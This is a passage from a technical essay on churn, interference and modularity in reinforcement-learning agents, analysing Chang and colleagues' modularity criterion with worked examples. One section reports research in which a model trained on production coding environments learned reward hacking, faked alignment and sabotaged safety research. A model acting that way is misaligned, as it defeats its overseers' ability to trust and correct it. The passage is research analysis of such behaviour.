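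A single update to the DQN variant used only 32 moments of play. If each update changes the preferred action in 10% of states, the preferred action in an average state changes a million times over a typical training run of ten million updates. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take for the preferred action to change in 10% of states, and the median guess was 1,000. Even in games where the agent's score had levelled off, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states.

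To find the cause, they took partly trained agents and changed one thing at a time. Churn changed little when they fixed the stream of experience or replaced the moving targets with the actual returns from each episode. It fell sharply only when the part of the network still in training was a linear function. Their best explanation is that churn needs both noisy updates and a network in which each update can affect every state and action. Churn also fell with a learning rule that artificially widens the gap between the best action and the rest, as one would expect if near-ties make reversals easy.

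The linear result fits the idea that shared weights couple the actions, because a linear output layer normally has separate trainable weights for each action. But it fits equally well with the idea that updates generalize across similar states, which could happen even if each action had its own network. An update that raised C's bid in one state would still raise it in similar states, and C could overtake A there without any change to A's network. Churn counts reversals from both causes, and the main comparisons include no agent with a separate network for each action, so the 9% figure does not measure interference between decision mechanisms.

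Churn can also help an agent explore. Schaul and colleagues switched off a DQN agent's random exploratory actions, and it still learned well on many games because its changing preferences made it try different actions. When they also removed most of the churn from its behaviour, performance collapsed in most games. An agent with perfectly stable bids would need some other way to explore.

### Attempts to reduce churn

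Tang and Berseth treat churn mainly as a fault and try to suppress it. They argue that it compounds in agents that train one network to estimate values and another to choose actions. Unintended changes in the value estimates alter the direction of policy updates, and unintended changes in the policy alter the targets used to train the value network.

They also point out a gap in a safeguard used by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular policy-gradient method. PPO limits how far each round of training can push the probability of an action, for example to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. The limit applies only to states in the current batch of experience. In other states, including ones the agent trained on a moment earlier, the probability can drift past the limit.

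Their method, called CHAIN, draws a second batch of experience at each update and penalises the network for changing its outputs there. Ideally the penalty would compare the outputs before and after the coming update. The updated network doesn't exist yet, so the method compares the current network with the previous one instead. With networks four times the usual width, the penalty raised PPO's average final return on three simulated walking tasks, with six runs each:

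| Task | PPO | PPO with the churn penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,014 | 4,917 |
| Humanoid | 2,998 | 4,831 |
| Walker2d | 3,795 | 4,668 |

The gains were less consistent in experiments on fixed datasets, where the penalty on policy changes raised the average score in five of six maze tasks and lowered it in the sixth, from about 30 to 27, though the error ranges overlapped. In the walking tasks, the agent sets continuous forces at each joint instead of choosing from a list of separate actions. These results show that limiting policy changes in states outside the current batch can improve scores, but they cannot show that separating the mechanisms for different actions would help.

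Later work has concentrated on agents that face one task after another. Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, linked churn to loss of plasticity, a gradual decline in a network's ability to learn anything new. As training went on, the matrix of inner products between the gradients for every pair of inputs fell in rank, which means the gradients lay in fewer independent directions. An update for one input then has fewer ways to avoid changing the outputs for others. Churn grew worse at the same time, and a version of the churn penalty slowed the fall in rank and improved learning on several standard benchmarks.

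*Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning*, a 2026 follow-up, changes the network instead of the training objective. It proposes layers that mix a fixed pathway, which has no trainable weights, with a trainable one, in proportions that depend on the input. An update cannot alter what passes through the fixed pathway, but it can alter how much the layer uses that pathway.

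*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) shows how an early error can last. At around the 80th round of training in Four Rooms, a small grid world, an agent trained with PPO lost behaviour it had already learned. It had misjudged the value of places it rarely visited, and its policy changed to avoid them, so it never collected the experience that would have corrected the estimates. A method that held the policy fixed until the value estimates had settled found the best policy. Likewise, in the three-room task, an agent that stopped opening A in the first room would never reach the third room, where it could learn about D.

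One experiment by Chang and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of shared weights between actions. They trained PPO agents on one short task, then on a second task that needed different actions, and then on the first task again. The agent with a single network for all actions was slow to relearn the first task. An agent with a separate network for each action's raw score relearned it about as fast as their best agent, which needed less than a tenth as much experience as the single-network agent. But separate networks did not speed up the move from the first task to the second. Chang and colleagues call for a theory of when separate networks matter more than independent corrections.

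### Gradient surgery

If the harm comes from gradients that point in opposing directions, one could remove the opposing part and keep the shared network. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed this in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, for networks that learn several tasks at once. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the directions in which tasks 1 and 2 would each like to move the weights. If their inner product is negative, the method replaces $g_1$ with

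$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{g_2 \cdot g_2}\, g_2$$

The method subtracts the part of $g_1$ that opposes $g_2$, which leaves a vector at right angles to $g_2$. It treats $g_2$ the same way, then adds the two results. If the inner product of $g_1$ and $g_2$ is positive, it leaves both gradients unchanged.

Suppose $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-2, 1)$. Their sum, (−1, 1), has inner products of −1 with $g_1$ and 3 with $g_2$, so task 2 improves at the expense of task 1. Surgery changes the two directions to (0.2, 0.4) and (0, 1), which add up to (0.2, 1.4). The inner products with the original $g_1$ and $g_2$ are now 0.2 and 1, so both tasks improve, though task 2 improves only a third as much as before.

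The method could treat decisions as it treats tasks, but it would not protect a decision that is already right. If A's bid has no error, its loss has no gradient, so there is no conflict for the method to remove, and a correction to C can still change A's bid. Protecting A would require using the gradient of the bid itself, or giving the agent a reason to keep training on A.

Gradients at right angles can still be algorithmically dependent. Let $p$ and $q$ be unrelated random numbers with a thousand digits each. The gradients $(p, q)$ and $(-q, p)$ have an inner product of zero, yet anyone who knows one can write down the other. Conversely, two long lists of positive numbers from unrelated sources of noise share no information, but their inner product is always positive. Gradient surgery can also create dependence where there was none, because it uses $g_2$ to calculate the new $g_1$.

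When two gradients are at right angles, a small step along one has a limited effect on the other's loss. This is a geometric property, whereas algorithmic independence concerns what we can learn about one correction from another. Chang and colleagues describe the 2020 method as enforcing linear independence, which is a weaker condition than being at right angles because it requires only that no gradient be a weighted sum of the others. They leave the precise connection between linear and algorithmic independence to future work.

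### Reward hacking that spreads to other behaviour

Large language models share weights on a far greater scale. The model picks one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes the probabilities of all the tokens with almost entirely the same weights. Reinforcement learning on one kind of task can therefore change how the model behaves on quite different tasks. Such a behaviour spans many tokens, so it is closer to a sub-policy than to a single decision mechanism.

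MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied a case of this at the AI company Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for instance by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. They taught a pretrained model about such tricks through synthetic documents or prompts, then trained it on coding environments that Anthropic uses for its real models. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to do harmful things it had not been explicitly trained to do. It pretended to share its developers' aims in 50% of responses on one test and sabotaged safety research in 12% of cases on another.

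The study does not isolate weight sharing as the cause, because the researchers did not compare the model with one whose coding behaviour and other behaviour ran on separate weights. One of their results suggests that sharing alone does not explain the spread. When they gave the model instructions during training that broke the association between cheating on these tasks and behaving badly in general, the model cheated just as often but the wider misbehaviour lessened, even though the amount of weight sharing was the same. Plausibly, shared weights make the spread possible, and what the model has come to associate with cheating determines how far the misbehaviour spreads.

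*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a later experiment that used reinforcement learning alone, without synthetic documents about cheating, and found much less spread. The model learned to cheat in context-dependent ways and sometimes found new tricks in unfamiliar environments, but its behaviour changed very little outside situations where it could easily gain reward.

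## The conditions for staying independent during learning, and the graph test for them

Giving each action its own network removes the shared weights, but one failed episode can still produce related corrections to all the networks. Chang and colleagues therefore require a modular agent's mechanisms to start out independent and to receive independent corrections at every update. They check the corrections by drawing the learning algorithm as a graph and inspecting it, which requires no training. The graph represents how an algorithm works well, but the argument linking it to independence has a serious gap.

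### Dynamic modularity

A person studying a fixed system can edit one mechanism, see what happens, and undo the edit before trying another. In a learning agent, the learning algorithm makes the edits, and each one starts from the result of the last.

Write $f^{k,i}$ for mechanism $k$ just before update $i$, $\mathbf{f}^i$ for all the mechanisms at that point, and $\mathbf{x}^i$ for the experience, which is the record of states, bids, choices and rewards. An agent has dynamic modularity if

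$$I(f^{k,i+1} : f^{j,i+1} \mid \mathbf{x}^i, \mathbf{f}^i) \stackrel{+}{=} 0 \quad \text{for all } k \neq j$$

Dynamic modularity treats the experience and the old mechanisms as background knowledge, so it can hold where static modularity fails. Suppose an episode contains 1,000 random bits and two mechanisms each store a copy. They now share 1,000 bits and fail static modularity. But the record of the episode already determines both copies, so the agent may still have dynamic modularity. The definition allows mechanisms to learn the same facts from the same episode, and rules out only shared information that neither the experience nor the old mechanisms can account for.

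### The modularity constraint

An update has two stages. Credit assignment, which Chang and colleagues write as $\Pi$, uses the experience and the current mechanisms to compute corrections $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_T$, one for each step of the episode. In a gradient-based agent, each correction is a gradient for the mechanism that acted at that step. The update rule then adds up each mechanism's corrections and uses the total to change its weights.

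The modularity constraint applies to the first stage:

$$I(\delta_1, \dots, \delta_T \mid \mathbf{x}, \mathbf{f}) \stackrel{+}{=} \sum_{t=1}^{T} K(\delta_t \mid \mathbf{x}, \mathbf{f}) - K(\delta_1, \dots, \delta_T \mid \mathbf{x}, \mathbf{f}) \stackrel{+}{=} 0$$

For someone who already knows the experience and the mechanisms, a joint description of the corrections is no shorter than separate descriptions of each one. This constraint covers all the corrections jointly, whereas both definitions of modularity compare mechanisms only in pairs.

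### From independent corrections to independent mechanisms

Theorem 3 of the 2021 paper connects the two definitions. It states that an agent has dynamic modularity at a given update if and only if its mechanisms had static modularity before training and credit assignment satisfies the modularity constraint. The proof is an induction over updates:

1. Before training, there is no experience to condition on, so dynamic modularity is the same as static modularity. Separate networks with independent random weights have it.
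2. Suppose the mechanisms are independent after some number of updates. By the modularity constraint, the next corrections share no information, so the totals for different mechanisms share none either.
3. The update rule combines each mechanism with its own total and with nothing else. Short programs that process unrelated strings separately cannot create shared information, so the new mechanisms are independent as well.

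The last step depends on Chang and colleagues' stated assumption that the update rule treats each mechanism separately. Plain gradient descent satisfies this assumption when the mechanisms share no weights. A common safeguard against very large updates violates it by shrinking all the gradients by the same factor if their combined length exceeds a limit, so the change to one mechanism depends on the corrections meant for the others. For example, with a limit of 1, corrections of 3 and 4 to two mechanisms have a combined length of 5 and shrink to 0.6 and 0.8. If the second correction had been 0 instead of 4, the first would have shrunk only to 1.

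Optimisers with a memory cause a subtler problem. Adam, which Chang and colleagues used in their experiments, keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients. These averages aren't part of the current experience or the current weights, so those for two mechanisms can share information from old episodes that the formula doesn't treat as known. Counting each mechanism's averages as part of that mechanism would fix this.

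The "only if" half of the theorem is harder to defend, because the proof only goes from the constraint to dynamic modularity, not the other way. Suppose the solution to a task is A, then B, then A, and credit assignment adds the same long random number to both corrections for A. The two corrections share that number, so the constraint fails. But B's mechanism never receives the number, so the updated mechanisms for A and B can still be independent.

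An independent start matters for static modularity, but the definition of dynamic modularity does not depend on it once training has begun. Suppose two mechanisms begin as exact copies, stored separately. The formula for dynamic modularity treats the old mechanisms as known, so the copied material no longer counts as shared. If the corrections are independent, the agent satisfies the formula after its first update, although the two mechanisms may still be nearly identical.

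### One graph for acting and learning

Because $K$ can't be computed, Chang and colleagues rely on Janzing and Schölkopf's algorithmic version of the causal Markov condition. It applies to a graph whose arrows show which strings are used to compute which others. Given the best compression of a string's direct causes, other strings it doesn't affect don't help compress it further. This condition lets one infer independence from the arrows alone.

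Drawing such a graph for a learning agent raises a difficulty. While the agent acts, a mechanism is a function that turns a state into a bid. While the agent learns, the same mechanism is data, a list of weights for the learning algorithm to change. The solution is to introduce an operation called APPLY, defined by

$$\text{APPLY}(f, s) = f(s)$$

A mechanism can now appear in the graph as an ordinary string that serves as an input to APPLY. Chang and colleagues call the complete graph the algorithmic causal model of learning. It repeats the same three stages at each update:

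- APPLY combines the mechanisms with the current state to produce bids. It also absorbs the environment, so its outputs include the next state and the reward.
- Credit assignment computes the corrections from the experience and the mechanisms. Every quantity it computes along the way, such as a sum of rewards, has its own node.
- UPDATE combines each mechanism with its corrections to produce the mechanism for the next round.

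Anyone with a learning algorithm's source code can draw its causal graph, whereas researchers who study natural systems usually have to infer the graph from data.

### Chains, forks and colliders

The rule for reading independence from a graph is d-separation. Two nodes are d-separated by a set of other nodes $Z$ if knowing $Z$ blocks every path between them, where a path may follow arrows in either direction. Three small arrangements of nodes cover every case, and a warehouse robot can illustrate them.

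| Arrangement | Example | When the middle node blocks the path |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | low battery → slow robot → late delivery | when it is in $Z$ |
| Fork | blurred camera ← dusty floor → slipping wheels | when it is in $Z$ |
| Collider | flat battery → stopped robot ← blocked aisle | when neither it nor anything it affects is in $Z$ |

In the chain, a low battery makes a late delivery more likely, but only by slowing the robot. Someone who knows the robot's speed learns nothing more about the delivery from the battery level. In the fork, a blurred camera is a sign that the wheels may slip, because dust causes both problems. Once we know how dusty the floor is, the blur gives no further information about the wheels.

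The collider works the other way round. Flat batteries and blocked aisles are independent, but if we know that the robot has stopped and then find that its battery is full, a blocked aisle becomes more likely. Knowing that an alarm triggered by the robot stopping has sounded has a similar effect, which is why the rule for colliders also covers whatever the middle node affects.

A longer path is blocked if any node along it blocks it. If $Z$ blocks every path between two nodes, it d-separates them. Verma and Pearl proved in *Causal Networks* (2013, first published in 1988) that nodes d-separated by $Z$ are independent given $Z$, as long as the graph correctly lists each node's direct causes. Janzing and Schölkopf proved the corresponding result for algorithmic independence.

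### The modularity criterion

Chang and colleagues' modularity criterion (Theorem 5) replaces the constraint with a test of the graph. If the graph is faithful, the constraint holds exactly when the experience and the current mechanisms d-separate each correction from all the others at every update.

The test is easy to apply because the experience and the mechanisms are the inputs to credit assignment, and everything else in that stage is computed from them. Two corrections fail the test if one is computed from the other, or if both are computed from the same intermediate quantity, which Chang and colleagues call a shared hidden variable.

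Take a learning rule that moves each bid towards the return that the agent actually received. In the three-room task with a discount factor of 0.9, a program would typically start in the last room and work backwards:

$$G_3 = r_3, \qquad G_2 = r_2 + 0.9\,G_3, \qquad G_1 = r_1 + 0.9\,G_2, \qquad \delta_t = G_t - b_t$$

Here $b_t$ is the winning bid in room $t$. The return $G_2$ goes directly into $\delta_2$ and, through $G_1$, into $\delta_1$. This gives a path with a fork at $G_2$:

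$$\delta_1 \leftarrow G_1 \leftarrow G_2 \rightarrow \delta_2$$

Neither $G_1$ nor $G_2$ is part of the recorded experience, so nothing blocks the path and the rule fails the test. A single-step rule compares each bid with the reward plus 0.9 times the best bid in the next room. It computes a separate target for each room, so it passes if the agent goes through each of the three rooms only once.

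If the inputs d-separate the corrections, the constraint holds by the Markov condition. Concluding that the constraint fails when they don't requires the converse assumption, faithfulness, under which every independence among the nodes corresponds to a d-separation in the graph.

Causal inference commonly assumes faithfulness, although in ordinary probability models two influences along different paths can cancel exactly and produce an independence that the graph doesn't show. The standard justification, which Janzing and Schölkopf explain for variables with finitely many values, is that the settings that do this form a set of measure zero, so a random choice of probabilities would almost never produce this cancellation. Chang and colleagues argue that since the initial weights are independent, only unusual data could make their graph unfaithful, and they exclude such cases from the theory.

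### Why a deterministic rule leaves nothing to share

The graph can also be unfaithful in a way that doesn't depend on the data. No published critique of the modularity criterion seems to raise this objection.

The constraint treats the experience $\mathbf{x}$ and all the current mechanisms $\mathbf{f}$ as known. These are exactly the inputs of credit assignment. If credit assignment is deterministic, anyone who has them can compute any correction given only the learning rule and the correction's index.

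Appendix B of the 2021 paper assumes that the operations inside credit assignment are programs of constant length, because they are things like addition and multiplication. A fixed arrangement of such operations also has constant length. As Janzing and Schölkopf do with the nodes of a causal graph, let us treat the number of corrections as a constant too. Then

$$K(\delta_t \mid \mathbf{x}, \mathbf{f}) \stackrel{+}{=} 0 \quad \text{for every } t$$

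The shared information cannot exceed the sum of these complexities, so it is also zero up to a constant. The modularity constraint therefore holds for every deterministic learning rule of this kind, including the rule above that shares $G_2$.

Suppose that in the solved three-room task, door C still opens and ends the episode, but the reward has dropped from 1 to 0. The backward rule sends corrections of −0.81 to A, −0.90 to B and −1.00 to C. Anyone who has the record of the episode and the agent's table can work out the correction for C, so knowing the correction for A as well adds no information, even though one bad outcome seems to have produced all three.

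Dynamic modularity becomes trivial for the same reason, since the new mechanisms are also the output of a fixed program run on $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{f}$. This is true even of mechanisms that share weights. Two mechanisms of the small Q-network described earlier share about 12,800 bits when training starts, but their updated versions share only a constant number of bits given the old weights and the experience. A single-network agent therefore satisfies the formula for dynamic modularity even though static modularity fails before training, when Theorem 3 requires it to hold.

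Theorem 5 is still logically valid, because it applies only if the graph is faithful. The backward rule satisfies the constraint but fails d-separation, so its graph is unfaithful and the theorem does not apply to it. The same is true of any deterministic rule of constant length with a shared hidden variable, and those are the rules the criterion was meant to detect.

### Deterministic nodes in causal graphs

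This problem is well known in causal inference. *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming* (2026) repeats the measure-zero argument for faithfulness but adds that deterministic variables often break faithfulness in practice. Its example is a chain A → B → C in which A alone determines B. Once we know A, B is constant and therefore independent of C, even though B directly causes C. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) uses the same kind of chain and warns that the PC algorithm, a standard method for inferring graphs from data, is not sound when some relations are deterministic.

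*Factored space models* (2024) gives an example with several numbers, their average, and a copy of the average with some noise added. The average directly causes the copy, but anyone who knows the original numbers can compute the average, so the average gives them no further information about the copy. Similarly, a return is a weighted sum of rewards, so anyone who knows the rewards can compute the return and learns nothing further from it. The paper concludes that when relations are deterministic, generally no graph has d-separations that match the independences exactly.

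Verma and Pearl described an extension of d-separation for graphs with deterministic nodes, in which the conditioning set $Z$ also blocks a path if it determines any node on the path. *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026) presents a version of this extension, called D-separation, as the notion to use for such graphs. Applying it to a deterministic learning rule makes the modularity criterion useless, because every algorithm passes. The experience and the mechanisms determine every quantity inside credit assignment, so conditioning on them blocks every path between two corrections.

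Janzing and Schölkopf make nearly the same observation in one of their proofs. They add each variable's noise to a causal graph as an extra cause, and remark that the Markov condition is then trivial for the original variables because their causes determine them completely.

### Two incompatible assumptions

The objection uses the assumption in Appendix B that credit assignment consists of constant-length operations. Lemma 4, which introduces the graph, assumes the opposite, that these internal functions do "not have length O(1)". *Neural Software Abstractions* (Chang, 2023), a dissertation by one of the paper's authors, repeats the lemma and the list of assumptions without resolving the conflict.

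Lemma 4 would avoid the triviality if it described real algorithms, but it doesn't. The constraint doesn't treat the code of the internal functions as known, so two corrections that pass through the same long function could share its description. A learning algorithm normally uses the same rule at every step, so if that rule had a long description, all the corrections would share it, and single-step rules would fail too. Repeated copies of one long function also violate Lemma 4's requirement that the internal functions be independent of one another. Treating the code as background knowledge removes the shared description, but then every correction again has constant complexity.

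If the test conditioned on less, for instance on the mechanisms but not the experience, almost every algorithm would fail it. The corrections of the backward rule would share information about the rewards, as intended, but many corrections from a single-step rule would also share information. The correction for the first room depends on the bids in the second room, and the correction for the second room depends on one of those same bids, so the two can share information about which state the agent reached.

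The criterion works as intended when credit assignment has its own source of randomness. Suppose it draws a random number of 1,000 bits and adds it to the corrections for A and C. Someone who knows $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{f}$ can subtract the rest and recover the number from either correction, so the two corrections share about 1,000 bits. The graph correctly shows one node feeding both. If credit assignment drew a separate number for each correction, the corrections would share nothing, and the graph would show a separate node for each number. Some algorithms use random numbers while learning, for example to choose which stored experience to train on. But the shared quantities that affect the criterion's verdicts, such as sums of rewards, come from the recorded experience and contain no new randomness.

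### What the graph still shows

The graph is still an accurate diagram of a computation even if the argument does not use algorithmic independence. It shows that the backward rule uses $G_2$ for two corrections and that the single-step rule gives each correction its own target. A programmer can follow the arrows from the third reward to see how a failure in the third room could affect the bid for A.

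As a test, though, the graph depends on how someone wrote the program. Suppose a programmer replaces the backward calculation with a separate sum for each room:

$$G_1 = r_1 + 0.9\,r_2 + 0.81\,r_3, \qquad G_2 = r_2 + 0.9\,r_3, \qquad G_3 = r_3$$

Each return now depends directly on recorded rewards, and no hidden quantity goes into two corrections. The new program passes the modularity criterion, although apart from rounding it computes the same corrections as the old one and trains the same agent. Conversely, if a program stores all its single-step corrections in one array before splitting them up, and we draw the array as a single node, the corrections all appear to share a cause.

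A standard way of drawing the graph, perhaps by merging calculations that repeat the same work, would need a rule for how finely to break up a calculation, because the sums for $G_1$ and $G_2$ overlap only in part. The criterion also gives only a yes or a no, so it cannot distinguish a shared quantity that barely affects the corrections from one that dominates them. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call for a way to measure the strength of algorithmic influence, which could turn the test into a penalty used during training.

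### Measuring influence directly

A more practical approach is to change something and see which corrections move. Keep the recorded states, actions and rewards fixed, change the bids of mechanism $j$ by a small amount, and recompute the correction sent to mechanism $k$. With $e$ for the fixed record, $b^j$ for the bids of mechanism $j$ and $\Delta$ for the change, the influence of $j$ on $k$ is

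$$M_{j \to k} = \frac{\left\| \delta^k(e,\, b^j + \Delta) - \delta^k(e,\, b^j) \right\|}{\|\Delta\|}$$

The other bids stay the same. Because the measurement changes bids instead of weights, it also works for mechanisms that share weights, where one cannot edit the weights of $j$ alone. It captures only the influence on the correction, so one would have to measure separately how far applying that correction moves other bids through the shared weights.

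This number leaves out the influence that the burrito shop example was about, in which one bad outcome affects every decision. To measure that, keep the mechanisms fixed and change a reward. For the solved three-room task, the two experiments change the corrections as follows:

| Change | Rule | Correction to A | Correction to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last reward falls from 1 to 0 | Backward returns | −0.81 | −0.90 |
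| Last reward falls from 1 to 0 | Single step | 0 | 0 |
| C's bid in the last room falls from 1.00 to 0.90 | Backward returns | 0 | 0 |
| C's bid in the last room falls from 1.00 to 0.90 | Single step | 0 | −0.09 |

Each rule is more independent than the other in one respect. Under the single-step rule, the bad outcome does not affect A and B at the time it happens, but B's correction depends on C's bid. The backward rule does not use the other mechanisms' bids, but it passes the bad outcome straight to every decision. Rewriting the sums does not change these results, because they depend on what the program computes and not on its intermediate steps.

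The measurement's result depends on the state, the episode and the size of the change. Under the single-step rule, raising D's bid in the last room from 0.90 to 0.95 has no effect on B, because C still has the highest bid. Raising it to 1.10 changes B's correction by 0.09. A useful measurement would have to average over many episodes and over changes of realistic size. It also wouldn't set a threshold for how much influence is too much.

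Chang reports a rougher measurement of modularity in an earlier chapter of the dissertation. Two agents learned to reach a green goal by choosing among ready-made sub-policies, and then the reward moved to a blue goal. One agent made all its choices with a single network, and the other consisted of separate bidders. During retraining, more weights changed in the single network than in the bidders, and they changed by larger amounts. Chang calls this suggestive but not comprehensive. The measurement doesn't show whether one mechanism's correction depended on another, because a large change in the weights could come from one mechanism that needed a large correction.

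### Independence from one update to the next

Chang and colleagues' theory also holds only in the limit of increasingly long strings, where constants can be ignored. For a real agent, those constants include the whole source code of the learning rule, which could easily be longer than the description of a small network.

Even if the criterion worked perfectly, it would apply only to a single update, and learning something new usually takes many. Chang and colleagues write that over several updates, the mechanisms would no longer be independent, even in an agent with dynamic modularity.

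The single-step rule shows how this happens. Return to the solved three-room task in which door C now earns nothing, and suppose the agent keeps its bids in a table and applies each correction in full at the end of an episode:

| After episode | C in the third room | B in the second room | A in the first room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
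| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

In the first episode, the rule changes only C. But the best remaining bid in the third room is now 0.90, so in the second episode the agent lowers B to 0.81, the same as the other doors in B's room. In the third episode it lowers A to 0.73, and A also loses its lead. If the agent finds door D and its reward during the second episode, D's higher bid can raise B and A again. Otherwise, the failure in the last room has removed the agent's preference for the right door in both earlier rooms.

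## Which reinforcement-learning algorithms pass the test

Chang and colleagues applied the modularity criterion to policy-gradient and temporal-difference learning. They concluded that all policy-gradient methods fail, as do temporal-difference methods that look several steps ahead, while single-step temporal-difference methods usually pass. Because any deterministic learning rule satisfies the constraint behind the criterion, these results don't establish whether the corrections are algorithmically independent. But they do show, for each family of methods, where the same number is used in several corrections, and we can calculate how much it changes each one.

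### Policy gradients and the softmax

Policy-gradient agents usually turn raw scores into probabilities with an operation called the softmax. For raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_N$, it gives

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The total in the denominator is the normaliser. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ and the result differs from what it expected by an amount $A$, called the advantage. A gradient step of size $\alpha$ then changes the score of each action $k$ by

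$$\Delta z_k = \alpha A\,(\mathbb{1}[k = a] - p_k)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[k = a]$ is 1 for the action taken and 0 for every other action.

Suppose an agent has three actions with scores 2, 0 and 0, which give probabilities of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. It tries the first action, receives an advantage of −1, and takes a step of size 1. The scores change by about −0.21, +0.11 and +0.11. The second and third scores rise even though the agent learned nothing directly about those actions. The changes always add up to zero because the probabilities add up to one.

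Separate networks don't prevent this. The second action's network still receives a push of +0.11 from an episode in which the agent never tried that action. In the three-room task, a penalty for C in the third room would raise the raw score for A in the same room. That does little harm there, but the same network also scores A in the first room, and that score could change too.

The proof that all policy-gradient methods fail depends on this normaliser, which Chang and colleagues write as $\sum_k b^k$. They say it links the corrections $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_T$ at different steps of an episode. But if the bids are action probabilities, as the paper defines them, they sum to 1 in every state, and a constant can't carry information between corrections. The sum varies only if the bids are exponentiated raw scores.

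The other problem is that each step has its own normaliser. The softmax in the first room sums the scores for that room, and the softmax in the third room sums a different set. The normaliser therefore links corrections to different actions within one step, whereas the modularity constraint concerns corrections at different steps. The diagram beside the proof, which Chang reprinted in the 2023 dissertation, shows a sum at a single step $t$ feeding the corrections to three neighbouring actions, but the caption describes a link across steps 1 to $T$.

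An agent with a discount factor of 0, which cares only about immediate rewards, is a counterexample to the literal claim. Its correction at each step uses only that step's reward and probabilities, and nothing computed for other steps. Extending the constraint to the corrections for every action at every step would repair the result, because the softmax alone would then violate the constraint.

Most practical policy-gradient methods would fail the test without this repair, because the advantage links one step to the next. Many train a second network, the critic, to estimate the value $V(s)$ of each state, and compute a single-step advantage as $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. In the three-room task, the critic's value for the second room raises the advantage of A in the first room and lowers the advantage of B in the second. If the critic overrates the second room by 0.1, A's advantage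 is 0.09 too high and B's is 0.1 too low. The critic's estimates are not in the record of experience as Chang and colleagues define it, so they count as a shared hidden variable.

### Returns over several steps

Temporal-difference methods that look more than one step ahead fail, according to Chang and colleagues, because a sum of rewards or advantages goes into several corrections. They include Monte Carlo learning in this group, which uses the actual return, like the backward rule discussed earlier. They also include generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which PPO normally uses. If $e_t$ is the single-step error at step $t$, GAE computes

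$$A_t = e_t + \gamma\lambda\, e_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2 e_{t+2} + \dots$$

The setting $\lambda$ ranges from 0, where the advantage is the single-step error, to 1, where it also includes errors through the end of the episode. Chang and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$ in their experiments, so an error ten steps after a decision has a weight of about 54% in that decision's advantage, and an error fifty steps after it has a weight of about 5%.

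Consider a chain with only the three correct decisions from the solved three-room task, so their values are still 0.81, 0.90 and 1. If the final reward drops to 0, the errors under GAE fall between those of the two rules compared earlier:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | −0.81 | −0.90 | −1.00 |
| GAE with $\lambda = 0.95$ | −0.73 | −0.86 | −1.00 |
| Single step | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |

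The criterion classifies Monte Carlo learning and GAE with $\lambda = 0.01$ the same way, although B would receive an error of only −0.009 under GAE.

As with the backward rule, a programmer can remove the shared sum by adding up each target separately. A multi-step method can therefore pass the test, contrary to the paper's proof that it must fail.

### Single-step temporal-difference learning

Q-learning, a single-step method, gives the action that the agent took the correction

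$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \max_j b^j_{t+1} - b_t$$

and gives every other action a correction of exactly zero. There is no softmax to spread the blame. The only intermediate quantity is the best bid in the next state, and two corrections share it only if two steps lead to the same state. Chang and colleagues therefore conclude that single-step methods pass as long as the episode contains no cycle of this kind.

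Suppose the agent opens A in the first room, tries the locked door D in the second, stays there, and then opens B. The first two steps both end in the second room, so the corrections to A and D both include 0.9 times the best bid there. If that bid is 0.1 too high, both corrections are 0.09 too high.

Chang and colleagues exclude such episodes as "non-generic", on grounds similar to those for assuming faithfulness. But they are common in tasks like theirs, where a wrong door leaves the agent in the same room. They acknowledge in the appendix that a suboptimal sequence of decisions could contain cycles even though the optimal one does not. In the three-room task, an untrained agent that picks among the four doors at random would enter some room more than once in about 97% of episodes. Even a fully trained agent that acts at random a tenth of the time would do so in about 15%. The condition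 therefore holds most often after the agent has learned most of the task.

The condition also applies only to a single episode. The agents in the experiments updated after every 4,096 steps, which would be more than a thousand episodes of the solved three-room task. The agent enters the second room in every one of those episodes, so corrections from different episodes share that room's best bid. Most of this sharing is harmless, because in a solved task nearly all of those corrections go to A.

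SARSA, named after the sequence of state, action, reward, state and action that it learns from, replaces the best bid with the bid of the agent's next action. Chang and colleagues treat this bid as a hidden variable too. But their record already contains all the bids and the agent's chosen action, so SARSA arguably has no hidden quantity to share, even in an episode with cycles.

Single-step corrections also depend on the next mechanism's bid, but the criterion does not account for this dependence. If B's bid is 0.1 too high, the corrections to A and B contain the same two errors that the faulty critic produced. The only reason the policy-gradient agent fails and Q-learning passes is that the record includes the bids but not the critic's estimates.

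### A second and third episode

In the three-room task, the single-step rule let a failure spread back over later episodes, but the other doors' bids of 0.90 in the last room limited the damage. The chain has no such alternatives. If the agent uses the single-step rule and moves each value by half its error at the end of an episode, the errors are:

| Episode | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |
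| 2 | 0 | −0.45 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.20 | −0.45 | −0.25 |

The first episode lowers C from 1 to 0.5. B still has a value of 0.90, but its target is now 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so its error in the second episode is −0.45. By the third episode, the failure also affects A.

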